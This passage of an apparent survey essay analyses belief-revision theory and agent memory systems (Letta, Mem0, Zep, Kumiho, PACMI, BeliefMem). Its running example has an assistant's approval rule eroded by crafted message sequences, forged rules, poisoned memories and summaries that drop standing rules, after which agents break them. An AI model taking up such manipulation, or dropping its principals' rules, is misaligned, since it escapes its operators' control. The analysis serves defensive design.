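Liberatore says that situations excluded like this remain impossible whatever inputs come later. His formal definition allows one exception, because an input that is true only in excluded situations resets the agent to total ignorance. If someone now sends ¬p, the assistant loses p, v and all its other beliefs, but does not come to believe ¬p. If the sender repeats ¬p, the assistant accepts it and excludes every situation where p is true.

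The two-message sequence is also dangerous here, even with p in place. The assistant treats the first message, v ↔ ¬p, as radically as it treated p, so only [p ¬v] stays on top and the other three situations go on the last level. The second message, v, is then true only in excluded situations, so it erases everything.

Irrevocable revision makes the commitment explicit. Krister Segerberg (1998) proposed it in *Irrevocable Belief Revision in Dynamic Doxastic Logic* as a model of suppositional reasoning, in which people accept something for the sake of argument. Fermé restates the theory in *Irrevocable Belief Revision and Epistemic Entrenchment*, using an entrenchment ordering whose top rank contains both the logical truths and the irrevocable commitments.

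An agent of this kind has a set K of sentences it believes, which includes a set V of irrevocable commitments. When it revises by A, it adds A to V, along with everything that A and V together imply. Revising by A and then by B always gives the same result as revising once by "A and B". If an input contradicts V, the agent's beliefs become inconsistent and it believes every sentence.

Suppose an attacker gets the assistant to accept ¬p before anyone has made p irrevocable. The falsehood is now permanent, so when the manager restates p, the assistant comes to believe everything, including both that the purchase needs approval and that it does not, instead of returning to the rule. The two messages have the same effect without stating ¬p, since the assistant treats them as the single input "v, and not p". If the firm had made p irrevocable first, the first message would have made ¬v irrevocable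 too, and the second would have left the assistant's beliefs inconsistent.

In the theory's original use, people can escape such a commitment. Segerberg observes, in a passage that Fermé quotes, that people who no longer want to honour it can abandon the debate and start another with different commitments. An agent whose suppositions end with the session could do the same, but an agent with persistent memory starts the next session with the same commitments unless someone clears them.

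A firm can avoid the collapse by reserving permanent exclusion for rules it enters itself and having the assistant refuse any message that contradicts them. The remaining situations then work like Sauerwald and colleagues' fixed list of admissible situations. If the assistant handles everything else by natural revision, then by the earlier argument about screening, no sequence of messages can remove p. But if the firm enters a forged rule by mistake, messages can't remove that rule either, because the assistant will refuse any that contradict it.

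### Inputs that carry a strength

In all these operators except the improvement operators, an accepted input goes straight to the top of the agent's ordering, whether it is a rumour or a signed instruction. Nayak proposed in 1994 that the input should itself be an ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an input is like a fragment of a belief state that the agent has to incorporate into its own, and both the input and the agent's state satisfy all the usual entrenchment conditions except Minimality.

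One way to combine the two, which generalises lexicographic revision, is to sort situations by the input's ordering and use the agent's old ordering to break ties. A plumber who is sure that the pipe has burst but less sure that Acme can come today could send the ordering

[burst, Acme available], [burst, Acme unavailable], [no burst].

If the assistant later learns that at least one of the two claims is false, it keeps its belief about the burst pipe and drops its belief about Acme's visit. If the plumber had stated both claims in one plain sentence, which belief the assistant dropped would have depended on its old ordering.

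*On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) similarly represents both beliefs and new evidence as preference relations. It adds postulates that determine a single result for any state and any evidence, and recommends this for safety-critical applications. A firm could then predict its assistant's response before deploying it, but the predicted response could still be wrong. Lexicographic revision also determines a single result from a given ordering, and an assistant using it gives up the approval rule after two messages.

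Sorting by the input first still gives every input priority over every old belief. To let a strong commitment outweigh a weak message, the agent has to measure both on the same scale, such as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's numerical rankings. Each input A comes with a number n. The agent shifts the situations where A is true until the most plausible of them has rank 0, and shifts the rest until the most plausible of those has rank n. Differences in rank within each group stay the same.

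Suppose the assistant holds p more firmly than before, with ranks of 0 for [p v], 1 for [p ¬v], 5 for [¬p v] and 6 for [¬p ¬v]. It receives v ↔ ¬p with strength n. The two situations where the message is true shift down by 1, which puts [p ¬v] at 0 and [¬p v] at 4. The other two shift up by n, so [p v] is now at n. When v arrives, the assistant compares [p v] at n with [¬p v] at 4:

- If n is below 4, it keeps p.
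- If n is exactly 4, it has no view on p.
- If n is above 4, it believes ¬p.

A higher rank for p would raise the threshold, so ranking a commitment highly now gives it some protection against a sequence of messages. Repeating the first message at the same strength before sending v doesn't weaken that protection, because the ranks don't change, whereas the shifting operator would count the second copy as further support. However, a sender who can choose n can claim a higher value.

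## How common memory systems overwrite and protect what they store

Common memory systems need some way to handle a new entry that conflicts with an old one. Whatever method they use implies a ranking, although they don't attach numerical ranks to their entries.

Suppose the purchasing assistant's manager is Dana, and its memory contains p (every purchase over $500 needs approval) and the note q (an urgent repair over $500 needs approval). The assistant then reads a test message, "Dana now approves only purchases over $800."

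The message most likely means that the firm has raised its threshold. If so, the assistant should give up p, keep the weaker rule that purchases over $800 need approval, and change q to match. It should also be able to look up the old rule, in case someone asks why it sought approval for a $600 order last spring. But the message might mean that a colleague now approves the smaller purchases, in which case the assistant should keep both p and q. If a supplier sent the message, the assistant should probably ignore it.

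### Editing entries in place

Letta, a platform for building agents, developed from MemGPT, a research system that let a language model manage its own memory. Letta's older design keeps an agent's most important memories in blocks, sections of text that appear in every prompt. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, each block has a label, a description of its purpose, a value and a size limit. By default, the agent can edit a block whenever it chooses.

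After Dana's message, the agent would probably change "$500" to "$800" in the block. The old figure would then disappear from the prompt, but an engineer could probably reconstruct it, because the platform keeps all messages and tool calls in a database, according to Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents*.

Programs can also write to a block directly, which replaces its entire value. If two programs write to the same block, the later write replaces the earlier one. Suppose a script reads the block, the agent raises the threshold, and the script then writes back its old copy with a new office address. The threshold returns to $500, even though nobody meant to reverse the change.

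A developer can prevent the agent from editing a block by marking it read-only. Letta gives the example of a block of company policies, where p would fit. This protects the text of p but not the agent's belief in it, because the agent can still write "Dana approves only purchases over $800" in another block, and its next prompt will contain both rules. Under credibility-limited revision, an agent with p in its core would have rejected the message entirely.

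Letta has since moved most agents' memory to text files in a git repository, which records every saved version. According to Letta's *MemFS* documentation, top-level files enter the system prompt on every turn and are meant to hold the agent's identity and critical workflow rules. The agent looks up other files when it needs them. If the agent changes the threshold, the firm can restore the old line from the repository.

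Keeping a history of a rule's wording doesn't ensure that the agent keeps using the rule. Letta's *MemFS* guide for its coding agent says that the agent itself moves files into and out of the directory that is always in its prompt. The agent can also launch a helper that splits, merges and reorganises files. The approval rule could therefore stop guiding purchases without anyone deleting it. Read-only files have stronger protection. Letta's *syncing-memory-filesystem* instructions tell the agent that it can't modify these files or remove the read-only mark.

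A-MEM, a 2025 research design, edits more freely. According to *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), it stores each memory as a note with keywords and tags, links related notes, and updates existing notes as new information arrives. Dana's message would become a new note, probably with links to p and q, and the model could then rewrite both, which would be useful here because q has to change along with p. But a related note can trigger a rewrite even if it contradicts nothing. If the model changes the meaning of p after a harmless message about Dana's holiday, it breaks AGM's Vacuity postulate. The earlier wording is lost unless the operator saves a copy of the old notes.

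Newer systems still overwrite records. *Uni-Mem* (October 2026) trains a model to manage a memory store with tools for searching, creating, updating and deleting records. An update replaces a record's text but keeps its identification number. The tool's instructions limit updates to explicit corrections or replacements of the same fact, so the model has to judge whether Dana's message qualifies.

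### Keeping the old entry beside the new one

Mem0, a widely used memory service, began with overwriting and later dropped it. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe the original method. A model extracts facts from each new pair of messages. For each fact, the program finds the ten most similar stored memories, and the model chooses one of four actions:

- **Add** the fact if no equivalent memory exists.
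- **Update** an existing memory with complementary information.
- **Delete** a memory that the fact contradicts.
- **Do nothing** if the store needs no change.

Depending on how the model interprets Dana's message, it might change p to $800, delete p, or treat the message as being only about Dana's role and add it as a separate fact. A variant that stored facts as a graph marked outdated relationships as invalid instead of removing them.

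In April 2026, Mem0 introduced a method that only adds memories and never overwrites or deletes them. Mem0 explained that overwriting had sometimes erased key details and deletion had sometimes removed information that mattered later. Mem0's *Platform* migration guide reports that the score on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 91.6. Mem0 redesigned its search at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from keeping old facts.

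The system still tries to identify outdated facts. Mem0's *Dream* documentation explains that when a new memory contradicts an old one, the system marks the old one as superseded and links it to its replacement. A normal search returns both and labels the old one, but a developer can ask for current facts only. Mem0's *Dream* announcement adds that the system takes no action in ambiguous cases. It might leave p active beside Dana's message, because the message has two plausible readings.

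The new method gives facts stated by the agent the same weight as facts stated by users. If the assistant mistakenly replies, "Noted, repairs no longer need approval," that statement can become a memory with the same weight as Dana's own words. An optional background process looks for patterns among a user's memories and stores them as new entries, with links to the evidence. It removes nothing, but after a series of approved repairs it might write "Dana approves Acme's repairs", which the assistant could take as standing permission.

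It is unclear how far an operator can protect a Mem0 memory. The announcement says Dream skips memories marked immutable, but the migration guide lists "immutable" among the settings Mem0 removed from its client libraries. A Mem0 plugin listed on SkillsMP lets users pin a memory to protect it from pruning, but pinning wouldn't stop the agent from storing a conflicting one.

Of the common systems, Zep keeps the most detailed history. Its engine, Graphiti, saves each original message and extracts facts from it as links between people or things (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*). A model compares new facts with related old ones. If two contradict each other over the same period, Graphiti sets the older fact's end date to the new one's start date. According to the paper, Graphiti "consistently prioritizes new information", and Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* confirms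 that it invalidates superseded facts without deleting them.

Zep stores two sets of dates for each fact, one for when it was true and one for when the system recorded or retired it. Suppose a $500 approval threshold rose on June 1, but the assistant was not told until June 10. Zep can mark the $500 rule as ending on June 1 and the change as recorded on June 10. An auditor can then see that a $600 order on June 5 needed no approval, and why the assistant asked for it anyway.

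End dates work better for rules that change than for reports that were false all along. If the assistant learns that its paper supplier was never closing, and the model dates the correction to the day it arrived, the record will treat a revision as an update and imply that the supplier had been closing until then.

Keeping the old fact also doesn't guarantee that the system will treat it as outdated. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) ran Graphiti on 385 difficult tests of forgetting. Graphiti passed 24% of the tests with time qualifiers (its best category), 13% of those that replaced a fact in different words, and 1 of the 40 that combined several facts. These figures probably understate its ability, since the tests check for particular wording and Graphiti rephrases the facts it stores.

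*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes two other recent designs that also keep history. APEX-MEM only appends to its store and resolves changes when someone asks a question, while TOKI keeps overridden facts in audit records.

### Commercial assistants

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT saved these memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. If a user had mentioned Dana's new threshold in passing, ChatGPT might have saved nothing and kept using the old one.

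ChatGPT's newer background process, dreaming, uses many conversations to rewrite its memories and needs no such cue. It would probably replace the $500 rule with the $800 one, and might mention the old threshold as a past fact. Users can read a summary of their memories, correct or dismiss details, and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a version history or a way to lock an entry. The original conversation may still contain the old rule, but the user would have to find it.

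*New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar process that Anthropic offers to developers, in which a scheduled review of past sessions and memory stores extracts patterns and curates memories. The instruction files that users write for Claude Code are easier to protect, because users can keep them under version control and check any change.

### The orderings these methods imply

Unlike systems built on belief revision postulates, none of these designs explicitly defines an entrenchment ordering. Zep's method in effect always favors the newest information, applying the Success postulate to every message, even a direct denial of p. A read-only block implies a fixed ordering with two levels: entries the agent can edit and entries it can't.

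Letta's editable memory, A-MEM and the original Mem0 let the language model choose what to overwrite and what to keep. If the model chooses differently in identical cases, no single entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how strongly they resist being given up, can describe its choices. The model may also respond differently to two logically equivalent wordings of the same information, which would violate the Extensionality postulate.

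In Mem0's current design, much of the ordering happens during search. According to the migration guide, retrieval ranks the most relevant and current information higher. A question about an urgent $600 repair might therefore rank q above Dana's new threshold, while a question about Dana might rank the threshold above q. In AGM, an agent's beliefs don't depend on which question someone asks.

Every system that compares new facts with old ones has to find the old ones first. Mem0's announcement gives the example of an agent that stores "moved to Osaka" without retrieving "lives in Tokyo", so both stay active. In Mem0's production data, the median active project has a few hundred memories that duplicate or contradict others. The purchasing assistant could likewise update p but miss q, and then keep asking for approval of $600 repairs. StateMem, which the clinical paper also describes, tries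 to prevent this by tracking dependencies between entries.

A wider search would still miss some conflicts if the model compared entries only in pairs. The plumber's denial of q conflicts only with p and b (an urgent repair is a purchase) together, so a pairwise check would accept the denial and keep both p and b, leaving the memory inconsistent.

### Separating identity from experience

Some designers put durable commitments where ordinary experience can't change them. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, divide an agent into identity, memory and a "body" of code, prompts and tools. Memory can grow from day to day, but identity changes only under declared authority, and each change creates a new version. The design aims to keep an agent the same when its operator replaces the model or the server.

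The firm still has to decide whether the approval rule belongs to identity or memory. Dana's message can't change a rule in identity without authorisation, but an ordinary note might change one in memory. Zhao and Zhao's design allows some commitments to enter memory, so dividing the two doesn't determine where the rule belongs.

Their benchmark, PAI-Bench, tests whether agents remember and follow an identity that someone has installed. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, write this identity as a contract, I = (C, L, Q, V, O, G):

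- **C** contains the agent's name and core properties.
- **L** records its lineage and relationships.
- **Q** contains its mission and durable commitments.
- **V** contains its values and which takes priority in a conflict.
- **O** describes how it usually works.
- **G** states who may change the contract and how.

The test program writes the contract to a private file, which the agent reads at the start of each new conversation. The program then runs 32 probes, each of which requires the agent to state facts about its identity, make decisions, resist false claims, follow authorised updates or return to an earlier version. Zhao and Zhao ran the probes on 16 invented identities with three OpenAI models, collecting 1,536 responses. A separate model graded the responses.

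The agents often left out details about themselves that they could recall. They named their "direct parent", the identity before theirs in the lineage, in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe who they were and where they came from. In a follow-up with eight identities, a prompt that listed the required details raised the number of descriptions containing three key identifiers from none to seven. This suggests that the agents still had the details but the open question failed to elicit them.

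Average grades ranged from 53% to 70% for resisting false claims and from 52% to 89% for handling updates, depending on the model and the set of identities. These measures are rough because each model answered each probe only once per identity, and a second grading model scored the same answers 12.5 percentage points lower on average. In the update probes, authorised changes came as system messages and unauthorised ones as user messages, so an agent could pass by accepting only changes in system messages. That rule wouldn't help if Dana and the plumber both write by email.

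*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the identity record, or manifest M, from a log of events E and a table of learned facts S. Consolidation is a function f from E to S. The manifest has a cryptographic hash, h = SHA256(M), a short code that in practice changes whenever M does.

The proof that learning preserves identity relies on f being able to write only to S. Running f any number of times therefore leaves M unchanged, and the hash h stays the same because it depends only on M. The proof is sound, but it doesn't rule out changes to the manifest made by anything other than f.

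In their example, a robot fails three times to lift a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons, then succeeds twelve times with 25. The program groups these events and stores a recommended force of 25 newtons, with a confidence value and a link to the evidence. The planner, which chooses the robot's actions, can read this fact but can't edit it or the manifest. In simulations, a planner with learned facts made about 80% fewer unproductive attempts than one without memory. The hash did not change in a separate check.

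Dana's message shows the limits of this method for an office assistant. The program skips events without enough structured data, so it might learn nothing from a sentence in an email. If p is in the manifest, the firm has to issue a new manifest to raise the threshold, which changes the hash. The method stores learned facts under the old hash and provides no way to share them between identities. A legitimate change to one rule would therefore cut the assistant off from what it had learned, unless the firm transferred those facts itself.

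Behaviour can change while the hash stays the same. Qin and colleagues accept that a planner's behaviour may drift over many years as facts accumulate, and that anyone who can write false events to the log can alter the facts the planner learns. An assistant could have p in its certified manifest and still buy a $600 item without asking, because a learned fact suggests that Dana doesn't mind.

| System | Implied ordering | Protected region | Recovering the old rule |
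|---|---|---|---|
| Letta blocks | Model's judgement; last write wins between programs | Read-only blocks | From stored messages and tool calls |
| Letta files | Model's judgement | Read-only files | From the git history |
| A-MEM | Model's judgement | None specified | Only from a separate copy |
| Mem0 in 2025 | Model's judgement | None specified | Not from the active memories, except in the graph version |
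| Mem0 since April 2026 | Newest wins if the conflict is clear; otherwise search ranking | Immutable memories, if the setting is still available | From the superseded entry |
| Zep | Newest wins | None specified | From the dated fact and the original message |
| ChatGPT | Model's judgement, in the background | None specified | Possibly from old conversations |
| Identity contract (Zhao and Zhao) | Fixed list, open only to authorised changes | The contract | From an earlier version |
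| Hashed manifest (Qin and colleagues) | Fixed list, closed to learned facts | The manifest | From a saved manifest; the hash only reveals a change |

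## Memory systems built on belief revision postulates

In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Park (2026) tries to prove that Kumiho, an implemented memory system that Park's company sells as a cloud service, satisfies AGM's basic revision postulates. Kumiho's storage design resembles the tools that film and game studios use to track versions of their files. Park compared its operations with the postulates after the storage was designed.

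### How Kumiho stores and changes beliefs

Kumiho stores each memory as an item with a series of saved versions that nobody can edit. Park calls these versions "revisions", but they are not the AGM operation of that name. A tag, such as "current", points to one version, and the agent can move it to another. Links between versions record, for example, that one supersedes another or depends on it.

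The belief base contains the statements in every tagged version:

B(τ) = ⋃ φ(τ(t)) for all tags t

Here τ(t) is the version that tag t points to, and φ gives the statements in that version.

Suppose the purchasing assistant stores the $500 approval rule as an item, and Dana, the manager, raises the threshold to $800. The assistant saves a new version, links it to the version it replaces, and moves the "current" tag to it. The $500 version stays in the database but leaves the belief base, unless it still carries another tag, such as "initial". Kumiho also records every tag change, so an auditor can find out what the assistant believed last Tuesday, and an operator can restore the old rule by moving the tag back.

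Kumiho retracts a statement by removing the tags from every version that contains it. It can also mark the whole item as deprecated, which hides it from the agent's searches.

### What the proofs establish

Park's proofs treat each stored statement as a triple of item, field and value, such as ⟨color-pref, summary, "warm tones"⟩. The logic makes all triples independent, so none implies or contradicts another. The table compares Park's claims with what follows from this assumption.

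| Postulate | Park's claim | Result for independent triples |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Proved | Holds |
| Inclusion | Proved | Holds |
| Vacuity | Proved | Fails when a new version drops an old statement |
| Consistency | Proved | Holds for any list of triples |
| Extensionality | Proved | Holds, because only identical triples are equivalent |
| Relevance and Core-Retainment | Proved | Fail when a version contains several statements |
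| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Argued, not proved | Open |
| Recovery | Deliberately rejected | Fails |

In Park's main example, a user who preferred warm tones now prefers cool ones. Kumiho replaces the old preference, and Park counts this as satisfying Consistency. But the triples recording the two preferences don't formally contradict each other, so a system that never removed anything would also satisfy it in this example.

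The same assumption undermines the proof of Vacuity, which requires an agent to keep all its old beliefs when the input contradicts none of them. Formally, "cool tones" contradicts nothing, so Kumiho should also keep "warm tones". Park argues that no tag needs to move when there is no contradiction, but Park's definition of revision always moves a tag. In a later case study, a user's favourite colour changes from blue to black, and Park says that Vacuity doesn't apply because the two beliefs contradict each other. That is the natural reading, but it conflicts with the proof of Consistency, which relies on triples never contradicting each other.

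Park could repair this by adding a rule that no item has two summaries at once. Park warns that richer logics can run into known impossibility results, but saying that two particular triples can't both be true takes only propositional logic, which AGM already covers. Consistency would then be a real requirement, and the agent would have to find every entry that conflicts with the new one, as Park already concedes for compound inputs.

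Extensionality also has a practical gap. A language model turns each remark into a triple, and Park acknowledges that the model may word the same preference differently on two occasions. Kumiho would then treat the two triples as unrelated statements.

### Beliefs stored together

Suppose one item, "Dana's instructions", contains two rules: deliveries should come in the morning, and purchases over $500 need approval. In June, Dana asks for afternoon deliveries. The new version replaces the whole item, so the assistant has to include the approval rule again. If it writes only the new delivery time, the approval rule disappears from the belief base, even though nobody contradicted it or decided to drop it. This is drift by the definition used here, and it can happen without an attacker.

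A firm can avoid this by giving each belief its own item, an option Park offers. Park also considers having a language model merge the old version with the new information, but leaves it for later work because the result would depend on how the model interpreted the conflict.

Contraction has the same weakness. If the assistant gives up the delivery time, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version, which also removes the approval rule. Core-Retainment permits this only if the approval rule helps to imply the delivery time, which it doesn't. Park concedes that a belief stored alongside the removed one need not entail it, but wrongly treats being stored together as enough to satisfy the postulate. Park states Relevance as the same condition, without the usual requirement about what remains, so the proof for Relevance fails for the same reason.

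Park's argument against Recovery starts with a version that holds three beliefs, A, B and C. Giving up A removes all three, and adding A back doesn't restore B and C. This violates Recovery, as Park intends, but the initial loss of B and C also violates Relevance and Core-Retainment. The latter two postulates do hold if every version contains a single statement.

Park also ran 49 automated tests of the seven postulates listed as proved, and Kumiho passed them all. Each test creates beliefs in an empty database, revises or removes some, and checks the result. The "adversarial" tests cover awkward inputs, such as items named "color" and "colour" or ten rapid changes to one item, rather than attempts to deceive the agent. The tests are useful evidence that the software does what Park intended, but the counterexample follows directly from the definition of contraction, so the tests either left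 out such cases or applied Park's looser reading of the postulates.

*Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) already cites Kumiho as a demonstration that Relevance and Core-Retainment are feasible for agent memory. The *reviser* project takes a stricter approach, using the proof checker Lean and admitting a revision operator only with machine-checked proofs that it satisfies the AGM postulates. A checker of that kind would reject a proof that substituted "stored together" for "helps to imply".

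### The missing entrenchment ordering

Kumiho also avoids the question that an entrenchment ordering is meant to answer. Suppose the plumber's Saturday message persuades the assistant to give up q, the belief that an urgent repair over $500 needs approval. Kumiho removes every version that states q. It keeps p (every purchase over $500 needs approval) and b (an urgent repair is a purchase), which together imply q, because it looks only for explicit statements of q. Park chose this design to avoid computing logical consequences. The language model can still infer q the next time it reads p and b.

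When a new statement should replace an old one, the agent chooses which item to revise. Kumiho carries out the revision but has no rule for choosing the item.

By Gärdenfors and Makinson's theorem, an agent that satisfies all eight revision postulates behaves as if it had an entrenchment ordering. Park doesn't construct one, which is why Superexpansion and Subexpansion remain open. Park considers three candidates and objects to each:

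- **Recency.** Newer beliefs are more entrenched. This overvalues new information, however weak the evidence for it.
- **Number of dependants.** A belief is more entrenched if more beliefs depend on it. This overvalues well-connected beliefs, even if the connections are weak.
- **Confidence.** A background process scores each memory, and higher scores mean greater entrenchment. The ordering is then only as good as the language model that assigns the scores.

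None of these would reliably protect the approval rule. Ranking by recency puts it below the plumber's message. The rule may have few dependants, because it mostly prevents purchases and so gives the assistant little to build later notes on. The background process assesses how useful a memory will be, which is different from how firmly the agent should hold it.

Park suggests ranking each type of belief by a different criterion. The system would rank preferences, such as liking cool tones, by how recently they were stated; facts, such as which port a service uses, by the number of supporting sources; and inferences, such as the likely cause of a failed deployment, by confidence score. This division is sensible for Park's examples, but a conflict between types still needs a common ranking. Park lists several ways to build one, including strict priority among the criteria and a weighted combination,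 but doesn't choose one. Doyle and Wellman's impossibility theorem applies here too, so Park would have to restrict the criteria or give some of them priority.

The scheme also has no type for standing rules. In Park's example, a colour preference has the type "decision", and the approval rule would probably have the same type. If the firm ranked decisions by recency, any later statement about approval would outrank the rule. The firm would need a separate type for commitments and a ranking criterion that considers who issued them. None of the three candidate criteria does this.

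Even a good ordering would make little difference while the triples remain independent, because giving up one triple never forces a choice between others. The ordering would matter only if the logic could also represent that p and b together imply q.

### Kumiho still accepts every input

Kumiho keeps the Success postulate, so revision always adds the new statement. Almeida and Casals list this unconditional acceptance of new information among the criticisms of AGM. If the agent revises the approval rule with a stranger's denial of it, the denial becomes the current version. The saved history makes the damage reversible once someone notices it.

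Kumiho's closest equivalent to a protected core is the tag "published", which marks items that a person or an approval process has validated. Its background process, Dream State, has a language model review memories and recommend which to deprecate. Dream State does not deprecate published items unless an operator switches off the protection, and by default it deprecates at most half of the memories it reviews in one run. The firm could tag the approval rule as "published" to protect it from this process. Park describes no similar guard against ordinary revision.

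Search can also return outdated beliefs. After the user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, a search for "favorite color" returned both versions and ranked blue higher (4.70 against 3.27). The only tag Park mentions on the old version had already moved to the new one, so by Park's definition the search should not have returned the old version. Kumiho relies on an instruction in the agent's prompt to prefer the newer memory. An assistant could therefore have the $800 threshold in its formal belief base and still act on the $500 one.

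Kumiho does well on tests of recall. On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a system can connect a remark to something relevant said weeks or months earlier, it answered 93.3% of 401 questions correctly. When the benchmark's developers repeated the test, they got a result in the mid-80s, still far above the 45.7% of the best published alternative. Park attributes the result largely to Kumiho enriching memories as it saves them, for example by adding imagined future situations in which they might matter. These results are not evidence for the postulates, because no test in the paper measures whether correct revision improves an agent's behaviour. Park also notes that the original LoCoMo questions don't require a system to detect contradictions or replace beliefs.

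### Withdrawing conclusions when their premises fail

Kumiho can list the entries that depend on a changed belief. For example, if a user who liked warm tones now prefers cool ones, Kumiho can list an earth-tone palette that depended on the old preference. The palette remains in the belief base until the agent reviews it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PACMI*) describe a system that changes the status of such entries automatically. They present it as a descendant of truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. Those systems record the justification for each belief and, if a premise fails, withdraw the conclusions that depended on it.

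PACMI stores memories in a graph whose links show which entries support others and which entries later decisions used. When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with the stored memories. If the evidence updates a memory, PACMI marks that memory as superseded and follows its links, marking the entries it supported as "needs verification" and the decisions that used those entries as "historical only". PACMI keeps every entry, but ranks the affected ones lower in searches about the present and the historical ones higher in searches about the past.

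PACMI handles the search for a new paper supplier, a case that joint revision of beliefs and intentions handled badly. When the current supplier says that it is staying open, PACMI supersedes the report of its closure, marks the search as needing verification and treats any decision to run down the stock as a historical record. The assistant no longer has to keep a goal at full strength just because it is still achievable.

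Marking a standing rule "needs verification" is also better than deleting it. Suppose the firm adopted the approval rule because its insurer required one, and the insurer then drops the requirement. Dana may still want the rule, so the assistant should ask her. But PACMI would mark the rule "needs verification" even if an auditor had independently recommended it, because it downgrades an entry if any path from a superseded memory reaches it. A classical truth maintenance system keeps a belief that still has another valid justification.

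Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 invented cases, with three questions about each: one about the present, one about the past and one that assumed something outdated. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, while the strongest alternative, modelled on A-MEM, made 29. The entire difference came from the questions with outdated assumptions. A system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, which supports keeping old entries.

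Most of PACMI's advantage came from a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question. Without this check, errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions rose from 3 to 50. Without the step that follows links to dependent entries, total errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). Each case had six old memories, and the model received up to five entries at a time, so it could usually work out the answer even if the entries were labeled wrongly. Following links might help more with a larger memory.

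The benchmark also supplied the correct dependency links, and every case used the same short chain. A deployed agent would have to infer the links from text. If it missed the link between the supplier's closure and the search, the search would continue, and if it invented a link to the approval rule, PACMI could downgrade the rule for no reason. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), a newer paper on dependency-aware revision, recommends letting users correct and delete dependency links as well as memories. It also tests how memory revision affects an agent's later actions, which PACMI's question-answering benchmark does not.

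### Keeping rival conclusions

Sometimes an agent doesn't yet have enough evidence to decide which conclusion is right. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of what they call a self-reinforcing error. An agent's requests to an online service time out, so it records that the service has failed and stops using it. As a result, it never discovers that the problem was temporary.

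Their system, BeliefMem, keeps rival conclusions about the same subject and shows them to the agent with a score for each. A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. If the conclusion has score s and a new observation supports it with strength d, the score becomes

1 − (1 − s)(1 − d), up to a maximum of 0.99.

This formula, called noisy-OR, treats each observation as independent support. An observation of strength 0.5 raises a score of 0.7 to 0.85, and a second of the same strength raises it to 0.925. The score would rise just as much if both observations came from the same plumber repeating himself. BeliefMem shares this weakness with the shifting operator.

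An observation that supports a rival conclusion cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25, however high it was before. Suppose the approval rule has reached 0.99 after years of confirmation. If the assistant extracts a denial of the rule from one email, the rule's score falls to 0.25 and the denial enters at 0.7 or more. If Dana then restates the rule with strength 0.8, its score rises to 0.85 and the denial's falls to 0.25. The claim the assistant received last therefore ranks highest.

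Unlike a system that overwrites, though, BeliefMem still shows the assistant the rule. An assistant that sees both conclusions might reasonably ask Dana before paying. The scores offer limited guidance because a language model estimates the strength of each observation. Liao and colleagues say the scores are not calibrated probabilities, and the scores of rival conclusions can add up to more than 1.

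BeliefMem performed well in tests where the agent could gather more evidence. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it completed 59.9% of tasks using half the available memories, compared with 54.0% for the next-best system and 22.4% for an agent without memory. When Liao and colleagues replaced its rival conclusions with single definite ones, its completion rate fell to 28.7%. On LoCoMo, BeliefMem had a smaller lead, scoring 42.4 on word overlap with the correct answers, compared with Mem0's best published result of 41.0.

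They also planted false conclusions in the agent's memory for ALFWorld. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that kept only one conclusion, and took 4.75 steps on average. But unlike a household agent, which can look in a cupboard for a cup, the purchasing assistant can't observe whether Dana still wants to approve repairs. If it pays for a repair without asking and nobody complains, it may record the payment as further support for the false belief that approval is unnecessary.

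## Commitments lost when memory is summarised

Compaction can remove a commitment even when no new information has arrived. This is how Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to take no action. Later studies measured how often this happens and what agents do afterwards.

### Why a summary drops standing rules

*Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual way to summarise an agent's history. When the history reaches a set length, the agent pauses while a model writes a summary. The program then replaces the history with the summary, and the agent resumes. Programs often do this well before the context window is full, because models become less accurate as their context grows.

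When a summary leaves something out, the agent can't recover it from the summary alone. *KVMem* (2026) expresses this as C(H₁) = C(H₂), meaning that two different histories, H₁ and H₂, can produce the same summary. Suppose Dana tells the purchasing assistant to order nothing from Acme until she has seen a quote. If the summary reads "Comparing suppliers for the boiler repair; Acme is cheapest", the assistant is in the same position as one that never received her instruction.

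The model writing the summary has to predict what the agent will need later. According to *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people and models naturally describe progress in positive terms, such as what the agent has done and what remains. Rules often concern what the agent must not do, when it should stop or whose approval it needs. A summary can omit these rules and still look complete.

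Training may make models more likely to drop rules from their summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a model to write summaries and complete coding tasks, which raised its score on a bug-fixing test by 6.6 percentage points. Such training would reward keeping a rule in the summary only if breaking the rule lowered the score. Summaries also lose information needed for the task. When *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacted the histories of successful runs partway through, twelve leading models averaged only 56.7% on the same tasks.

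In AGM's terms, the loss of Dana's instruction is a contraction with no input and no reason, which the Relevance and Core-Retainment postulates forbid. No program with limited space can meet that standard indefinitely. AGM doesn't limit how much an agent can store, so it has no account of discarding beliefs to save space.

### What agents do after losing a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine scenarios. Each begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work then fills the history, compaction follows, and the agent receives a request to do something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's next tool call breaks the rule. Each scenario was run three times on seven models under seven conditions, or 1,323 episodes in total.

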